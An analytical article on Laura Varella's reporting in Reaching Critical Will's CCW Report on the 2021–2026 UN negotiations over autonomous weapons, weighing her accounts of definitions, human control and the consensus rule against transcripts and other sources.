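# Laura Varella's reporting on autonomous weapons negotiations at the CCW

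## Who Laura Varella is and what she reports on

Laura Varella is the Coordinator of Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), a feminist peace organisation. She reports on government talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular kinds of arms. Most of her writing on the subject appears in the CCW Report, Reaching Critical Will's bulletin on the talks. She is open about wanting them to end in a binding treaty.

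Her training is in law. The biography on Reaching Critical Will's *Staff* page lists a Bachelor of Laws from the State University of São Paulo, a master's degree in international law from the Graduate Institute in Geneva, and human rights work with non-governmental organisations in Brazil. She first worked for Reaching Critical Will as a consultant, mainly on explosive weapons in populated areas, meaning the bombing and shelling of towns. (WILPF's *Advancing Peace through Feminist Activism for Disarmament and Demilitarisation*, a page that lists the team, has her as Programme Associate instead of Coordinator.)

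Varella's job is to support WILPF's advocacy and research, and to monitor disarmament meetings and report on them. In Reaching Critical Will's *December 2025 E-News* (2025), her colleagues also describe doing both advocacy and analysis at that year's autonomous weapons talks. Varella therefore reports on negotiations that her own organisation is trying to influence.

### The weapons, the Convention and the expert group

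An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is, roughly, a weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention, though UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, points out that states have not agreed on a definition. Some weapons with autonomous functions are old. A landmine works by itself once activated, and some missile defence systems detect and engage targets on their own. Loitering munitions, which first appeared in the 1980s, wait around an area until an operator or their own sensors find a target, then attack it. None of this requires artificial intelligence, though AI can extend what such weapons do. UN documents use the term *lethal* autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), but states disagree about whether to include "lethal".

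The CCW has 128 states parties, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2025). Its full title gives two grounds for acting against a weapon, excessive injury and indiscriminate effects (United Nations, 2022). The detailed rules are in protocols, each on one kind of weapon or hazard, including mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and unexploded munitions left behind by war. States join the protocols separately. At the November 2023 annual meeting, for example, Singapore announced that it had joined the Convention and Protocols I, III and IV, and the United Kingdom said that it would ratify Protocol V, as Varella and Acheson (2023) reported in *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes*. A ban on autonomous weapons would be another protocol, as the Arms Control Association's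 *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* explains.

The states parties, which the treaty calls High Contracting Parties, meet every year. They also hold a larger Review Conference about every five years, where they consider proposals for new protocols. The sixth took place in December 2021, and the parties set the seventh for 16–20 November 2026.

Between these meetings, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE) does the detailed work. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the group's origins to informal expert meetings between 2014 and 2016. The parties set up the GGE at the end of 2016, and it began work in 2017. Any state party can send a delegation, and observers usually attend and speak as well. Observers include UN agencies, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and non-governmental organisations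 such as WILPF, through which Varella attends. The GGE cannot make law. It submits a report, and the states parties decide what to do with it. From 2024 to 2026, its discussions centred on a "rolling text", a set of draft elements for a possible agreement that the Chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, revised repeatedly.

The GGE's 2022 mandate, as recorded in the United Nations report, required the group to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus", and the CCW as a whole follows the same practice. A decision passes without a vote if no state party objects, so any one of the 128 can block it.

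Much of the discussion concerns international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict. IHL already applies to every weapon, autonomous or not, and, among other things, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants. States disagree about whether autonomous weapons also need their own rules.

Many of those who think so favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The regulations might limit the kinds of target a weapon may attack, and where and for how long it may operate.

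In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. According to UNODA, he proposed prohibiting systems that function without human control or oversight and cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law, and regulating all other autonomous weapons.

### The mandates from 2021 to 2026

A mandate is the decision that sets what the GGE works on, for how long and towards what result. Four mandates cover the years in question.

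- 2021: the GGE was to develop a "normative and operational framework" for these weapons, a phrase that Acheson (2021), in *Disrupting denialism*, discusses. It held three sessions between August and December, on dates that UNODA lists.
- 2022: the Sixth Review Conference told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", in the wording that appears in Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus Through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021). The group had ten days of meetings.
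- 2023: the annual meeting of 2022 asked it to intensify that work. Sessions followed on 6–10 March and 15–19 May, according to UNODA.
- 2024–2026: the annual meeting of November 2023 asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group had ten days a year, encouragement to finish before the end of 2025, and a deadline at the Seventh Review Conference.

The last four words of the 2023 decision matter because they leave open whether the "instrument" would be binding. Varella and Acheson quoted them at the time, but Varella (2025), in *Time to Safeguard Humanity from Automated Harm*, quotes the mandate without them and does not mark the cut. She also omits the reference to "other possible measures", part of which appears in the United Nations transcript of a 2026 meeting where somebody read the mandate aloud. Her shortened version makes the task look closer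 to drafting a treaty than it was. The omissions are probably just due to haste, but they are a reason to take the wording of formal decisions from the official documents rather than from her.

### What WILPF and Stop Killer Robots want

Stop Killer Robots is an international campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Varella's *Report of the Informal Consultation with Observers to the CCW* (2024), which covers the Chair's consultation in June 2024, describes the campaign's three demands. The campaign wanted a prohibition on systems that do not allow for meaningful human control and another on systems that target human beings. The remaining systems would be legal under positive obligations, or duties to act: users would have to keep the weapons predictable and understandable, and limit their targets and where and for how long they operate. Stop Killer Robots (2025) made much the same case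 to the GGE in September 2025, when it asked for prohibitions and positive obligations across a wide range of systems. Human Rights Watch's *Alternative Processes for Negotiating a Killer Robots Treaty* (2022) also calls for the two prohibitions and a set of regulations.

WILPF's position is nearly identical. Varella ends her February 2025 briefing by asking states for both prohibitions, rules to keep other systems under meaningful human control, and negotiations on a legally binding instrument (a treaty or protocol). She also wants the GGE to take up ethics, human rights law and international criminal law.

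The ICRC, whose work centres on IHL, also favours prohibiting systems that target people. In the June 2024 consultation, it gave more detail than Stop Killer Robots on the weapons to be regulated, recommending that they target only objects that are military by nature and be kept out of places where civilians are present. Varella quotes Stop Killer Robots, but it is her ally, so its agreement with her adds little as evidence, and less than the ICRC's does.

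### The CCW Report as a document

The CCW Report is published in numbered editions, with one volume a year. Volume 9 covers 2021 and Volume 14 covers 2026. Reaching Critical Will posts the articles on its website and offers each edition as a PDF. Idealist's *Reaching Critical Will*, a profile on a site for non-profit organisations, describes the programme's purpose as making UN disarmament forums more accountable and transparent through greater civil society participation.

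Some editions are briefings published shortly before a session. The February 2025 briefing recaps the previous year's talks, explains the state of the draft text and ends with six recommendations to delegations. It also contains an obvious slip. The Chair had assigned four of the text's five sections to two pairs of diplomats, but Varella lists both pairs as responsible for Sections II and V and names no one for III and IV.

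Varella writes an editorial after a session. *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW* (Varella, 2024) is typical, in that she quotes named delegations at length while arguing about what was wrong with the week. The PDF editions can also include topic-by-topic reports, and in that editorial she refers readers to one on the characterisation of LAWS (the GGE's word for a working definition) for examples of states' objections. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) is a report of this type on the November 2024 annual meeting. It covers autonomous weapons, incendiary weapons, mines and gender in turn and lists which states took which side, though Varella warns that it is not exhaustive. The 2025 equivalent, *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (Varella, 2025), is short because, as she notes, the whole meeting lasted 31 minutes.

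The bulletin also covers informal consultations, the meetings that a chair holds between sessions. These accounts are the closest the bulletin comes to minutes, though some include more comment than others. Varella's piece on the June 2024 consultation sets out who proposed what, with almost no comment. Her account of an online consultation sixteen months earlier, *Report on the GGE Virtual Informal Consultation* (Varella, 2023), records Russia's call for states to "build bridges" and immediately adds that the call contradicts Russia's own behaviour. The type of edition is therefore a poor guide to how much opinion it contains, and readers have to separate observation from judgement sentence by sentence.

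Researchers have still used the bulletin as a record. *Crunch Time on Killer Robots*, by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, takes states' positions from the UN's audio recordings and, in some cases, from the CCW Report of October 2021. The 2023 yearbook of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, cites an editorial from July 2022 alongside the official session report and an interview with a diplomat. Some of the events Varella covered also have official accounts. For example, *Chair's summary* (den Bosch, 2024), which the Chair issued under his sole authority, also covers the informal consultations of May and June 2024.

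### Who wrote what

Ray Acheson, the Director of Reaching Critical Will, wrote much of the CCW Report, so readers can easily mistake Acheson's writing for Varella's, or Varella's for Acheson's. No signed work by Varella on the 2021 talks has turned up. Acheson signed at least eight of that year's editions, from *The imperative of preventing autonomous violence* (2021) in July to *Multilateralism vs. consensus in the quest for a mandate* (2021) in December. Moyes (2021), a guest from the campaign, signed another, *Drawing bold moral lines against autonomy in weapon systems*.

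In 2022 Acheson's name is on the opening editorial, *Autonomous weapons in a time of war*, on the July editorials whose authorship is clear, and on November's *Procedural tyranny continues at the CCW*. The bulletin came out much more often then. A Reaching Critical Will index lists five editions on five consecutive days that July, while later sessions usually got a single editorial after they ended.

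Varella's earliest known signed piece is the consultation report of February 2023. Acheson wrote both session editorials that year, *Taking on the War-Builders* (2023) and *Time to Leave the CCW Chatbox* (2023), but from mid-2024 Varella's byline is more common. Varella's later editorials are *Disarmament is Always the Smartest Choice* (2025) and *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (2026). Acheson wrote again in January 2026, reporting on a consultation in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026).

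| Edition | Date | Author | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vol. 11 No. 1 | February 2023 | Varella | Online consultation |
| Vol. 11 No. 2 | March 2023 | Acheson | GGE session |
| Vol. 11 No. 3 | May 2023 | Acheson | GGE session |
| Vol. 11 No. 4 | November 2023 | Varella and Acheson | Annual meeting |
| Vol. 12 No. 1 | March 2024 | Acheson | GGE session |
| Vol. 12 No. 2 | June 2024 | Varella | Consultation with observers |
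| Vol. 12 No. 3 | September 2024 | Varella | GGE session |
| Vol. 12 No. 4 | November 2024 | Varella | Annual meeting |
| Vol. 13 No. 1 | February 2025 | Varella | Briefing before a session |
| Vol. 13 No. 2 | March 2025 | Varella | GGE session |
| Vol. 13 No. 3 | June 2025 | Unclear | Online consultation |
| Vol. 13 No. 4 | September 2025 | Unclear | GGE session |
| Vol. 13 No. 5 | November 2025 | Varella | Annual meeting |
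| Vol. 14 No. 1 | January 2026 | Acheson | Consultation with observers |
| Vol. 14 No. 2 | March 2026 | Varella | GGE session |

Varella also signed the AWS Diplomacy Report of May 2025, a separate publication on consultations at the UN in New York.

Varella's signed editorials cover three of the six formal GGE sessions provided for in the 2024–2026 mandate: August 2024, March 2025 and March 2026. Reaching Critical Will's summary of the September 2025 session, *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025), is unsigned. The final session ended in the early hours of 5 September 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), and no signed piece by Varella about it has been found.

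## What she recorded states saying about definitions and human control

The longest-running argument in Varella's session reports is about which weapons the talks cover. By March 2025, it had narrowed to the word "lethal" and the phrase "identify, select, and engage".

### "Lethal" and the three tasks

According to Varella, Russia argued at the March 2025 session that "lethal" means, at a minimum, ending lives. Russia conceded that the word might also cover harming people's health, but not damaging objects. Singapore wanted it to refer to weapons "designed to kill". Varella also lists Israel, South Korea and the United States as supporters of restrictive readings, but does not quote them. Norway objected that such a reading would limit the subject to anti-personnel weapons, although IHL covers more than those.

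Varella presents the insistence on "lethal" as an attempt to narrow the talks, and some of its supporters said that was their aim. In August 2024 she quoted Israel as arguing that including non-lethal force could bring in law enforcement, which it considers outside the CCW's mandate. The Chair's summary of that session, by in den Bosch, gives two more reasons for keeping the word, without naming states. Some delegations wanted to keep defensive weapons out of any ban, and the GGE's mandate uses "lethal". Their opponents replied that lethality is a consequence of how somebody uses a weapon, and that IHL gives no grounds for treating it as a property of the weapon.

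The dispute over the verbs was about whether a system must do all three tasks by itself to count as an autonomous weapon. Varella calls requiring all three the cumulative approach, and again treats it as a way to narrow the scope. Switzerland said it would be very sceptical of a text that combined a cumulative definition with a limit to lethal systems.

A less suspicious explanation is that states meant different things by "identification", as Mei Ching Liu, an analyst at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, found while observing both 2025 sessions. Some used it for everything from finding a new target to matching it with the intended one, while others meant only classifying a target as the intended one. Sri Lanka wants a treaty that prohibits these weapons, so its position also counts against Varella's reading. In March 2026 it supported putting "identify" back into the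 draft, arguing that identifying and selecting are separate steps, and in the same speech it asked for wording to stop "identify" from shrinking the scope, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

The Chair's compromise, in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) of that December, kept the adjective and all three verbs, as some states wanted. For the other states, it added that a system still counts if a human sets the target's parameters, or if somebody uses it only to injure people or damage objects. These additions removed much of the effect of the adjective and verbs.

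### An example: a weapon that hunts radars

This invented case illustrates the effect of the wording. A commander loads a loitering munition with the radio signature of one type of air-defence radar and sends it over a stretch of front line. The munition detects a radar with that signature, selects it as a target and destroys it, without anyone having specified which radar to hit or where.

If loading the signature counts as identifying the target, the munition performs only two of the three tasks alone, so a strictly cumulative definition, which requires all three, does not cover it. Pakistan warned about this in September 2025 and again the following March, saying that a state could claim its weapon merely acts on preloaded data.

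| Definition | Does it cover the munition? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, March 2025: "lethal" means designed to kill | No | Its purpose is to destroy equipment |
| Russia, March 2025: "lethal" excludes damage to objects | Probably not | The target is an object, though its crew may die |
| Chair's first draft, August 2024: selects and engages without further human intervention | Yes, unless "lethal" has a narrow meaning | The munition picks the individual radar |
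| Identify, select and engage, with no clarification | Disputed | It depends on whether the commander "identified" the target |
| Rolling text, December 2025 | Yes, on the natural reading | Human-set parameters do not exclude it, and neither does damage to objects |
| US proposal, March 2026 | Probably | The commander chose a type, and the munition chose the target |
| Chair's stated reading, September 2026 | Yes | The munition chooses within a category of targets |

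Pakistan thought that "parameters" in the December text might not include signatures or image libraries, and proposed adding "profiles". The Chair addressed this concern on the last day of the September 2026 session, according to a United Nations transcript. He recorded the understanding that a weapon still meets the definition if humans give it a category of targets and it decides which objects in that category to attack. He also said that what matters is a system's capability, whatever its designers intended.

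In March 2026, France and the United States both said that a munition that only homes in on a particular radar chosen by the commander falls outside the definition of autonomous weapons, because a human has selected the target.

At the same meeting, the United States counted close-in weapon systems and air defences as LAWS, although these mostly shoot at missiles and aircraft. That list is hard to reconcile with the narrowest readings of "lethal", but the United States still wanted the phrase "with lethal force" in the text. Either its position had changed since March 2025, or Varella had grouped it in her one-line summary with states whose view it did not fully share.

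Varella also overstates the stakes when she asks whether states would be comfortable with some or most autonomous weapons having no regulation whatsoever. Weapons outside the definition would be exempt from the new rules but still subject to IHL, as France pointed out in 2026.

### Human judgement and control

Varella thought the March 2025 discussion of human control was among the GGE's most thorough in years, because the Chair pressed delegations to explain their positions. Delegations disagreed over the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", in which "context-appropriate" allows the amount of control to vary with the situation. Under the December 2025 text, humans need to exercise this judgement and control so that a weapon's use and effects comply with the law. The text lists ways to achieve this, including a responsible chain of command, a means of deactivating the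 weapon, and limits on its targets, area, duration and number of attacks.

Opponents said that IHL contains no such term. Israel had made a similar argument in March 2023, saying, according to Acheson, that IHL does not require human control because it does not prescribe how states should comply with its rules. In March 2026 the United States proposed replacing the phrase with "good faith human judgement and care". Varella reported that many delegations found this insufficient to protect civilians or uphold the law.

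She does not give the US's reasons for the proposal, but offers as context the US military's use of AI for targeting and its quarrel with the AI company Anthropic. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, traces the US position to a 2012 Pentagon directive that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. On this view, no single threshold fits every weapon. A system that shoots down drones, for example, may need less human input in the moment than a loitering munition over a city. Because the directive is more than a decade older than the quarrel, the quarrel explains less than Varella implies.

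Pakistan and the ICRC both answered the objection about existing law. Pakistan argued that states should ask whether the safeguards can meet this century's problems, not whether the words already appear in IHL. The ICRC said the text should restate existing rules, clarify how they apply to autonomous weapons, and add specific measures. According to Acheson, Palestine had made a similar argument in 2023, saying that IHL does not address explainability or traceability because its drafters did not have to deal with autonomous machines.

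These replies are effective against the claim that a term must already be in the law, since states set up the CCW to add rules on particular weapons. But they do not address the complaint that the phrase is ambiguous, which is the reason Liu gives for the opposition to it.

Pakistan clarified the difference between "care" and "control" in September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of that session. It explained that care is a standard of conduct, whereas it wanted humans to keep a capacity to act. A commander could take every care before launching a weapon and still have no means of restraining it.

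By then the Chair had suggested reversing the phrase to "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change because the old order suggested continuous human supervision. Pakistan disliked it because "control" without "human" might suggest that a machine could control itself. Under a related Irish proposal, humans would keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout the operation. Singapore said this could be impractical for an air-defence system, which may have only seconds to respond to an incoming threat, too few for a person to intervene usefully. The ICRC said IHL requires humans to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, which does not necessarily mean controlling the weapon directly.

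In March, Varella wrote that the vast majority of states would accept nothing less than human control. She was broadly right about the substance but too confident that states would insist on that phrase. In September, Greece, Canada and Norway all said they could accept the reordered wording, provided the surrounding text kept humans responsible for the control.

### What to prohibit and what to regulate

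The two-tier approach attracted wide support partly because states could back it while disagreeing about what belonged in the prohibited tier. In February 2023 the United States suggested discussing prohibitions and regulations under separate headings, alongside characterisation and state responsibility, to accommodate those who favoured the approach. Varella was surprised that the United States did not mention its new political declaration on military AI, which does not recognise that some autonomous weapons should be prohibited.

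The contrast is real but weaker than she makes it. The United States was proposing how to organise a discussion, and a list of prohibited weapons could include only weapons that IHL already forbids. The United States had not agreed to a treaty either. Breaking Defense (2023) quoted a State Department spokesman as saying it was not the right time to negotiate one, because states still disagreed about which weapons they meant.

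Acheson's report on the session that March describes two versions of the prohibited tier that would cover far fewer weapons. France wanted to ban "fully autonomous" weapons, which it defined as those operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate the rest. Article 36, a non-governmental organisation, objected that this was a fantastical place to draw the line. Somebody has to build and deploy a weapon, so hardly any real system would qualify. Russia would have prohibited only weapons that clearly could never comply with IHL, and argued that militaries already operate many highly autonomous weapons, so all such weapons might be lawful in some circumstances.

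The ICRC's *Future generations must be protected* (2024) called for bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. The second ban would prohibit weapons that France and Russia would have allowed.

Most of the prohibitions in the Chair's August 2024 draft repeated existing international humanitarian law, but the draft also banned weapons operating "without appropriate control or human judgement". The December 2025 version omits that ban and says only that human judgement and control are needed. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch criticized the text for not making clear that weapons lacking such control should be prohibited.

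Another paragraph of the August 2024 draft required a weapon's effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". This means, roughly, that users should know what the weapon will do, it should do it consistently, and people should be able to reconstruct and explain afterwards what happened.

Russia proposed deleting the paragraph, arguing that the terms in it were not legal categories and that consensus on them was unlikely. The United States argued that the concepts lacked consensus, were not required by existing IHL, were unsuitable for a legal instrument, and were unhelpful at that stage. In den Bosch's summary confirms that a few delegations wanted the terms removed because they were not intrinsic to IHL. It also mentions a larger group that Varella's account omits, the many delegations that wanted a shared understanding of the words before using them.

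None of the four words appears in the December 2025 text. Acheson reports that in January 2026 some observers asked for the language on predictability, traceability and reliability to be restored. The text still achieves much of what predictability was meant to achieve, because it prohibits using a weapon whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. The August 2024 draft already had a similar rule. The loss of traceability is more serious, because the text directs states to investigate possible violations but does not require weapons to leave the records an investigator would probably need.

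### Human rights law and policing

The August 2024 draft also contained nothing on ethics or human rights law. This matters most for policing, where human rights law allows officers to use lethal force only as a last resort. A group of 16 states objected. Eleven were Latin American, and the others were Kazakhstan, Nigeria, Palestine, the Philippines and Sierra Leone. They wanted the text to draw on sources including human rights law, international criminal law, environmental rules and ethics. They cited the ICRC's view that existing IHL does not resolve every question.

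Israel wanted to keep law enforcement out, and Varella reports similar remarks from China and India. Austria replied that it wanted human rights law included because militaries would not be the only users of these systems. Amnesty International added that weapons have often passed from the battlefield to police and border forces. It also told delegations to find a forum that could deal with this if their own mandate prevented them from doing so.

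Amnesty's second point partly supports Israel's position, because the CCW is about armed conflict and a protocol to it is an awkward place for rules on policing. That is a reason to write those rules elsewhere, but it does not show that police use needs no rules.

The December 2025 text moved a little towards the 16. It calls for "due regard for ethical considerations" and for compliance with "international law, in particular IHL". The following September, Israel wanted to delete everything except IHL from the second phrase, to avoid importing obligations from other areas of law. Bangladesh, Panama and Pakistan defended the broader wording. The United States proposed "international law applicable in armed conflict", and Norway said it could consider this because it understood the phrase to include any human rights law that applies in war.

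### Checking her reports against other records

Varella's quotations closely match the transcript where one exists. Her March 2026 editorial quotes Belgium as warning that the draft could fall victim to a "consensus spree" and saying that the "bubble" of the talks needed to produce something for the real world. Both passages are in the United Nations transcript of the closing meeting.

However, Varella's quotations may not be fully independent of the transcript, which speech-recognition software produced. Both versions of the second quotation contain the words "and that's something with a real-world impact", where "thus" would make better sense than "that's". The Chair had told delegations that automatic transcripts of each day's proceedings would be available online, so Varella may have copied from them.

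She is more selective about context, and her editorial omits two points Belgium made in the same speech. Belgium argued that military commanders and the arms industry wanted clear rules because they could be held accountable when a weapon went wrong. It also warned that too much politics would halt the technical discussions. The first point would have helped her case for a treaty, though it is an unusual argument for a peace organisation to repeat.

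Varella probably misquoted the Chair once in her account of the March 2025 session. She gives the phrase as "human control and judgment", but Liu, who was also there, puts "judgement" first, as does the December text. The order hardly mattered at the time, but by September 2026 states were arguing over it.

Liu's account is a useful check because it describes the same divisions over "lethal", "identify" and human control without Varella's hostility to one side. The two agree on what the disputes were but differ over motives. Varella's reports are weakest on motives because she can record the reason a delegation gives but can only infer what it really wants.

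The official accounts are also more optimistic than Varella's. At the end of the March 2026 session, the Chair said that delegations had met his expectations on human involvement, and Austria spoke of a breakthrough on one key issue. Varella's editorial mentions neither statement. The Chair had an interest in reporting progress and Varella had an interest in showing obstruction, so the tone of either account isn't good evidence of how close the states were to agreement.

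Varella's lists of speakers show which states objected or agreed aloud, but they can miss states that were content with the text and did not speak. Switzerland, for example, told the March 2026 meeting not to take its silence on a paragraph as a lack of support.

Varella could not observe some of the negotiations. In August 2024 the ICRC complained that a draft contained language from closed consultations, and Panama and Costa Rica said that the Chair had left them out too. In March 2026 the Chair held two evening consultations, which Varella reported took place without civil society. The next day he said that the second consultation and that day's debate had brought ideas on human involvement closer together. Her reports can show what a delegation argued in open meetings before and after these consultations, but not what it offered or gave up during them.

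## What her record of procedure shows about the consensus rule

In September 2024, after a GGE session that had gone badly for supporters of a treaty, Varella argued that the number of states that agree makes no difference at the CCW. Because consensus works as a veto there, she wrote, "it will always be a small minority that will dictate the rules". In her view, heavily militarised states allow only outcomes that suit their national interests.

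Under a consensus rule, every decision that passes is by definition one that every party could accept, militarised or not. Whether a minority dictates is a question of fact. It would mean that the objectors usually get the text they want, and that the majority cannot get them to accept anything they would rather avoid.

The consensus rule gives every party the same veto, but it favours states that are happy with existing law, because that law stays as it is when a decision fails. These states lose little by blocking, whereas a state that wants new rules gains nothing by it. Russia can veto a strong text and keep existing law, for example, but if Austria vetoes a weak text, it gets no new rules.

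### The blocked sessions of 2021 and 2022

Varella's known reports start in 2023, so the evidence for these two years comes mainly from Acheson and SIPRI. *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, Boulanin's chapter in SIPRI's yearbook, is the more detached account. In 2021 the GGE failed to agree on a substantive report, largely because Russia, India and Cuba opposed most of the draft. The Belgian Chair, Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, could only issue the text as his own summary. The Sixth Review Conference that December had little to build on, and it renewed the old mandate with minor changes that delegations had mostly settled in private beforehand. Sixteen states, among them Brazil, Germany and South Africa, issued a joint statement condemning the abuse of consensus, referring to Russia without naming it.

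The next session opened on 7 March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia asked for a postponement, complaining among other things that sanctions had kept some of its experts from flying directly to Geneva. Two days into the five-day meeting, delegations were still arguing about whether and how to hold it. The Chair, Flávio Damico of Brazil, then made the session informal, which freed it from the normal rules of procedure. States discussed one another's written proposals, though Russia mostly kept silent.

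Looking back in February 2023, Varella wrote that Russia had prevented substantial discussions by insisting on informal talks. Boulanin's account suggests that she was partly wrong about the informal talks. Russia's obstruction lost the group two days, but the Chair used the informal format to get around it, which made some discussion possible.

The group met formally that July. Acheson (2022), in *Road to nowhere*, reported that the detailed conclusions on human control were cut from the final report because a handful of states refused them. Boulanin, whose account of that week relies partly on Acheson's, agrees that most of the original language was removed, leaving little more than a recommendation to intensify the talks in 2023. Many states wanted 20 days of meetings that year, but the group got the ten that Russia wanted.

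Russia did lose one argument that week, when it tried on the last evening to get non-governmental organisations out of the room and the Chair let them stay. Acheson lists 11 delegations that spoke up for them, including the United States.

These two years are the best evidence for Varella's thesis, but Cuba fits it badly. Cuba is hardly a leading developer of autonomous weapons, and it belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries whose 2022 working paper called for a binding instrument. Something other than an arms programme must explain its objections.

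### The mandate of 2023

The report of May 2023 was also weak. According to Acheson, it contained little beyond an instruction to states to comply with IHL, and it left the next mandate to the annual meeting in November. Acheson predicted that most states would ask that meeting for at least 20 days a year and for negotiations on a protocol, and would probably get ten days and more or less the old mandate.

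Acheson was right about the ten days and the refusal to negotiate, but the mandate did change. It now asked for elements of an instrument and ran for three years. The longer term gave the group some protection because it no longer needed every party to agree to a new mandate each November. Varella and Acheson still reported the meeting under a headline about lowest common denominator outcomes.

### Four drafts in one week

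Varella formed her thesis at the session of 26–30 August 2024. In den Bosch, by then the Chair, proposed four versions of the characterisation in five days, and she judged each significantly weaker than the last. To her, most states in the room seemed to agree. The fourth appeared on Friday afternoon, and Panama complained that it kept wording several delegations had rejected the day before and dropped phrases on human involvement that most of the room supported. Panama said the Chair could not "give preference to one very small group of states over the rest".

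If Panama was right, a minority can get its way without using its veto. The Chair eventually needed everyone's agreement, so he had a reason to draft text that would satisfy the states most likely to withhold it.

But these were only drafts, and Varella treated a bad week as if it had settled the matter. The group continued for two more years. According to a United Nations transcript, it ultimately considered but did not adopt definitions based on a weapon's designed purpose, the kind Singapore had wanted, so the states that favoured a narrow scope lost on this point.

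Varella's own tone had changed by then too. Varella described the March 2025 session as a bit more hopeful than earlier ones.

### Observers and the 31-minute meeting

Many of the procedural fights have been about who may attend or speak. Russia's objections to civil society pushed the annual meeting of November 2024 into informal mode, as Varella reported at the time. Two years later, Løvold (2026) wrote in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, in the newsletter Spoiler Alert, that diplomats expected Russia to challenge the custom of letting observers speak at the Seventh Review Conference, where the observers included the European Union. Such objections can use up a day or more of a five-day meeting, even if they fail.

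It is harder to assign blame for the shortened annual meeting of November 2025. Varella reported that it was cut from three days to one, had no general debate and ended after 31 minutes. Its president, Arthur Kafeero of Uganda, said his nomination depended on the shorter format. The Eastern European Group, one of the UN's regional groups, had given up its right to nominate a president for the Review Conference, so the Non-Aligned Movement had to find one. Varella inferred that few delegations wanted the job after so many procedural disputes. That is plausible, but she offers it as an impression and names no state that declined. The presidency eventually went to Julien Thöni of Switzerland, which belongs to neither group.

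The short meeting did the GGE little harm. It fixed the group's two sessions for 2026, on dates that UNODA confirms.

### How many states supported what

Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) has the fullest count of the majority that Varella writes about. The group monitors states' positions for Stop Killer Robots, so it has an interest in a high count, but it lists the states by name. The figures below are the group's, except for the March 2026 figure, which is from Varella, and the last one, which is from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

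| Date | States | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 42 | Joined a statement, read by Brazil, that they were ready to negotiate in the CCW on the basis of the rolling text |
| November 2025 | 44 | Endorsed the same statement as a working paper |
| End of 2025 | 46 | Endorsed either version |
| March 2026 | Over 70 | Had backed negotiations on the text by then, alone or in a group |
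| September 2026 | 76, of which 70 are CCW parties | The same measure, after the final GGE session |
| September 2026 | 130 | Had expressed general support for a legally binding instrument since monitoring began |
| November 2026 | 98 | Supported a legally binding instrument at the mid-point of the Review Conference |

Varella's numbers are accurate. Automated Decision Research recorded 26 new supporters in March 2026, bringing the total from 46 to 72. She also correctly lists 44 endorsers of the working paper.

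The figure of 130 states is based on statements collected over years of monitoring, while the figure of 98 apparently covers support at a single conference, so the difference does not mean that 32 states changed their minds. Some of the 76 states willing to negotiate on the text had not explicitly backed a legal instrument, so their willingness does not always mean support for a treaty.

Varella concluded in March that most states were ready to take the next step. This was only just true of the 128 CCW parties, the states that make the decision. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 of them as supporters, two more than half.

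The opposition is also larger than the few states Varella usually names. Of the 26 countries that spoke most at the March session, 13 supported a binding instrument, eight did not, and five had not declared a position. Russia spoke more often than any other country.

### The report of September 2026

Varella's known signed reports stop in March 2026, so the end of the story comes from other people.

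The GGE adopted its final report by consensus. Human Rights Watch blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening provisions that had wide support. The final version leaves out ethical considerations and the design and development of weapons, and it narrows the range of law that the text refers to. A week later, Austria also complained to the Review Conference's preparatory committee that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria wants a treaty as much as Varella does, so it is not a neutral source, but it saw the negotiations firsthand.

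The majority also gained something from the report, which defines the weapons and treats control and human judgement as necessary for complying with the law, even though the United States had refused the term "human control" in March. Austria called the common understanding "no minor feat". Some observers had expected less. Liu (2025), for example, thought in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the group might not reach consensus on the outstanding issues.

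States could agree on the text partly because they did not have to agree on its purpose. Türkiye joined the consensus after putting its interpretation on record. It said that the elements create no new legal obligations and that the references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing IHL. It also repeated its long-held position that the GGE's work should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one. By contrast, 76 other states saw the text as a basis for negotiations.

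In November 2025, Varella hoped the GGE would finish with a strong recommendation to negotiate. The report instead recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and decide by consensus how the group should continue.
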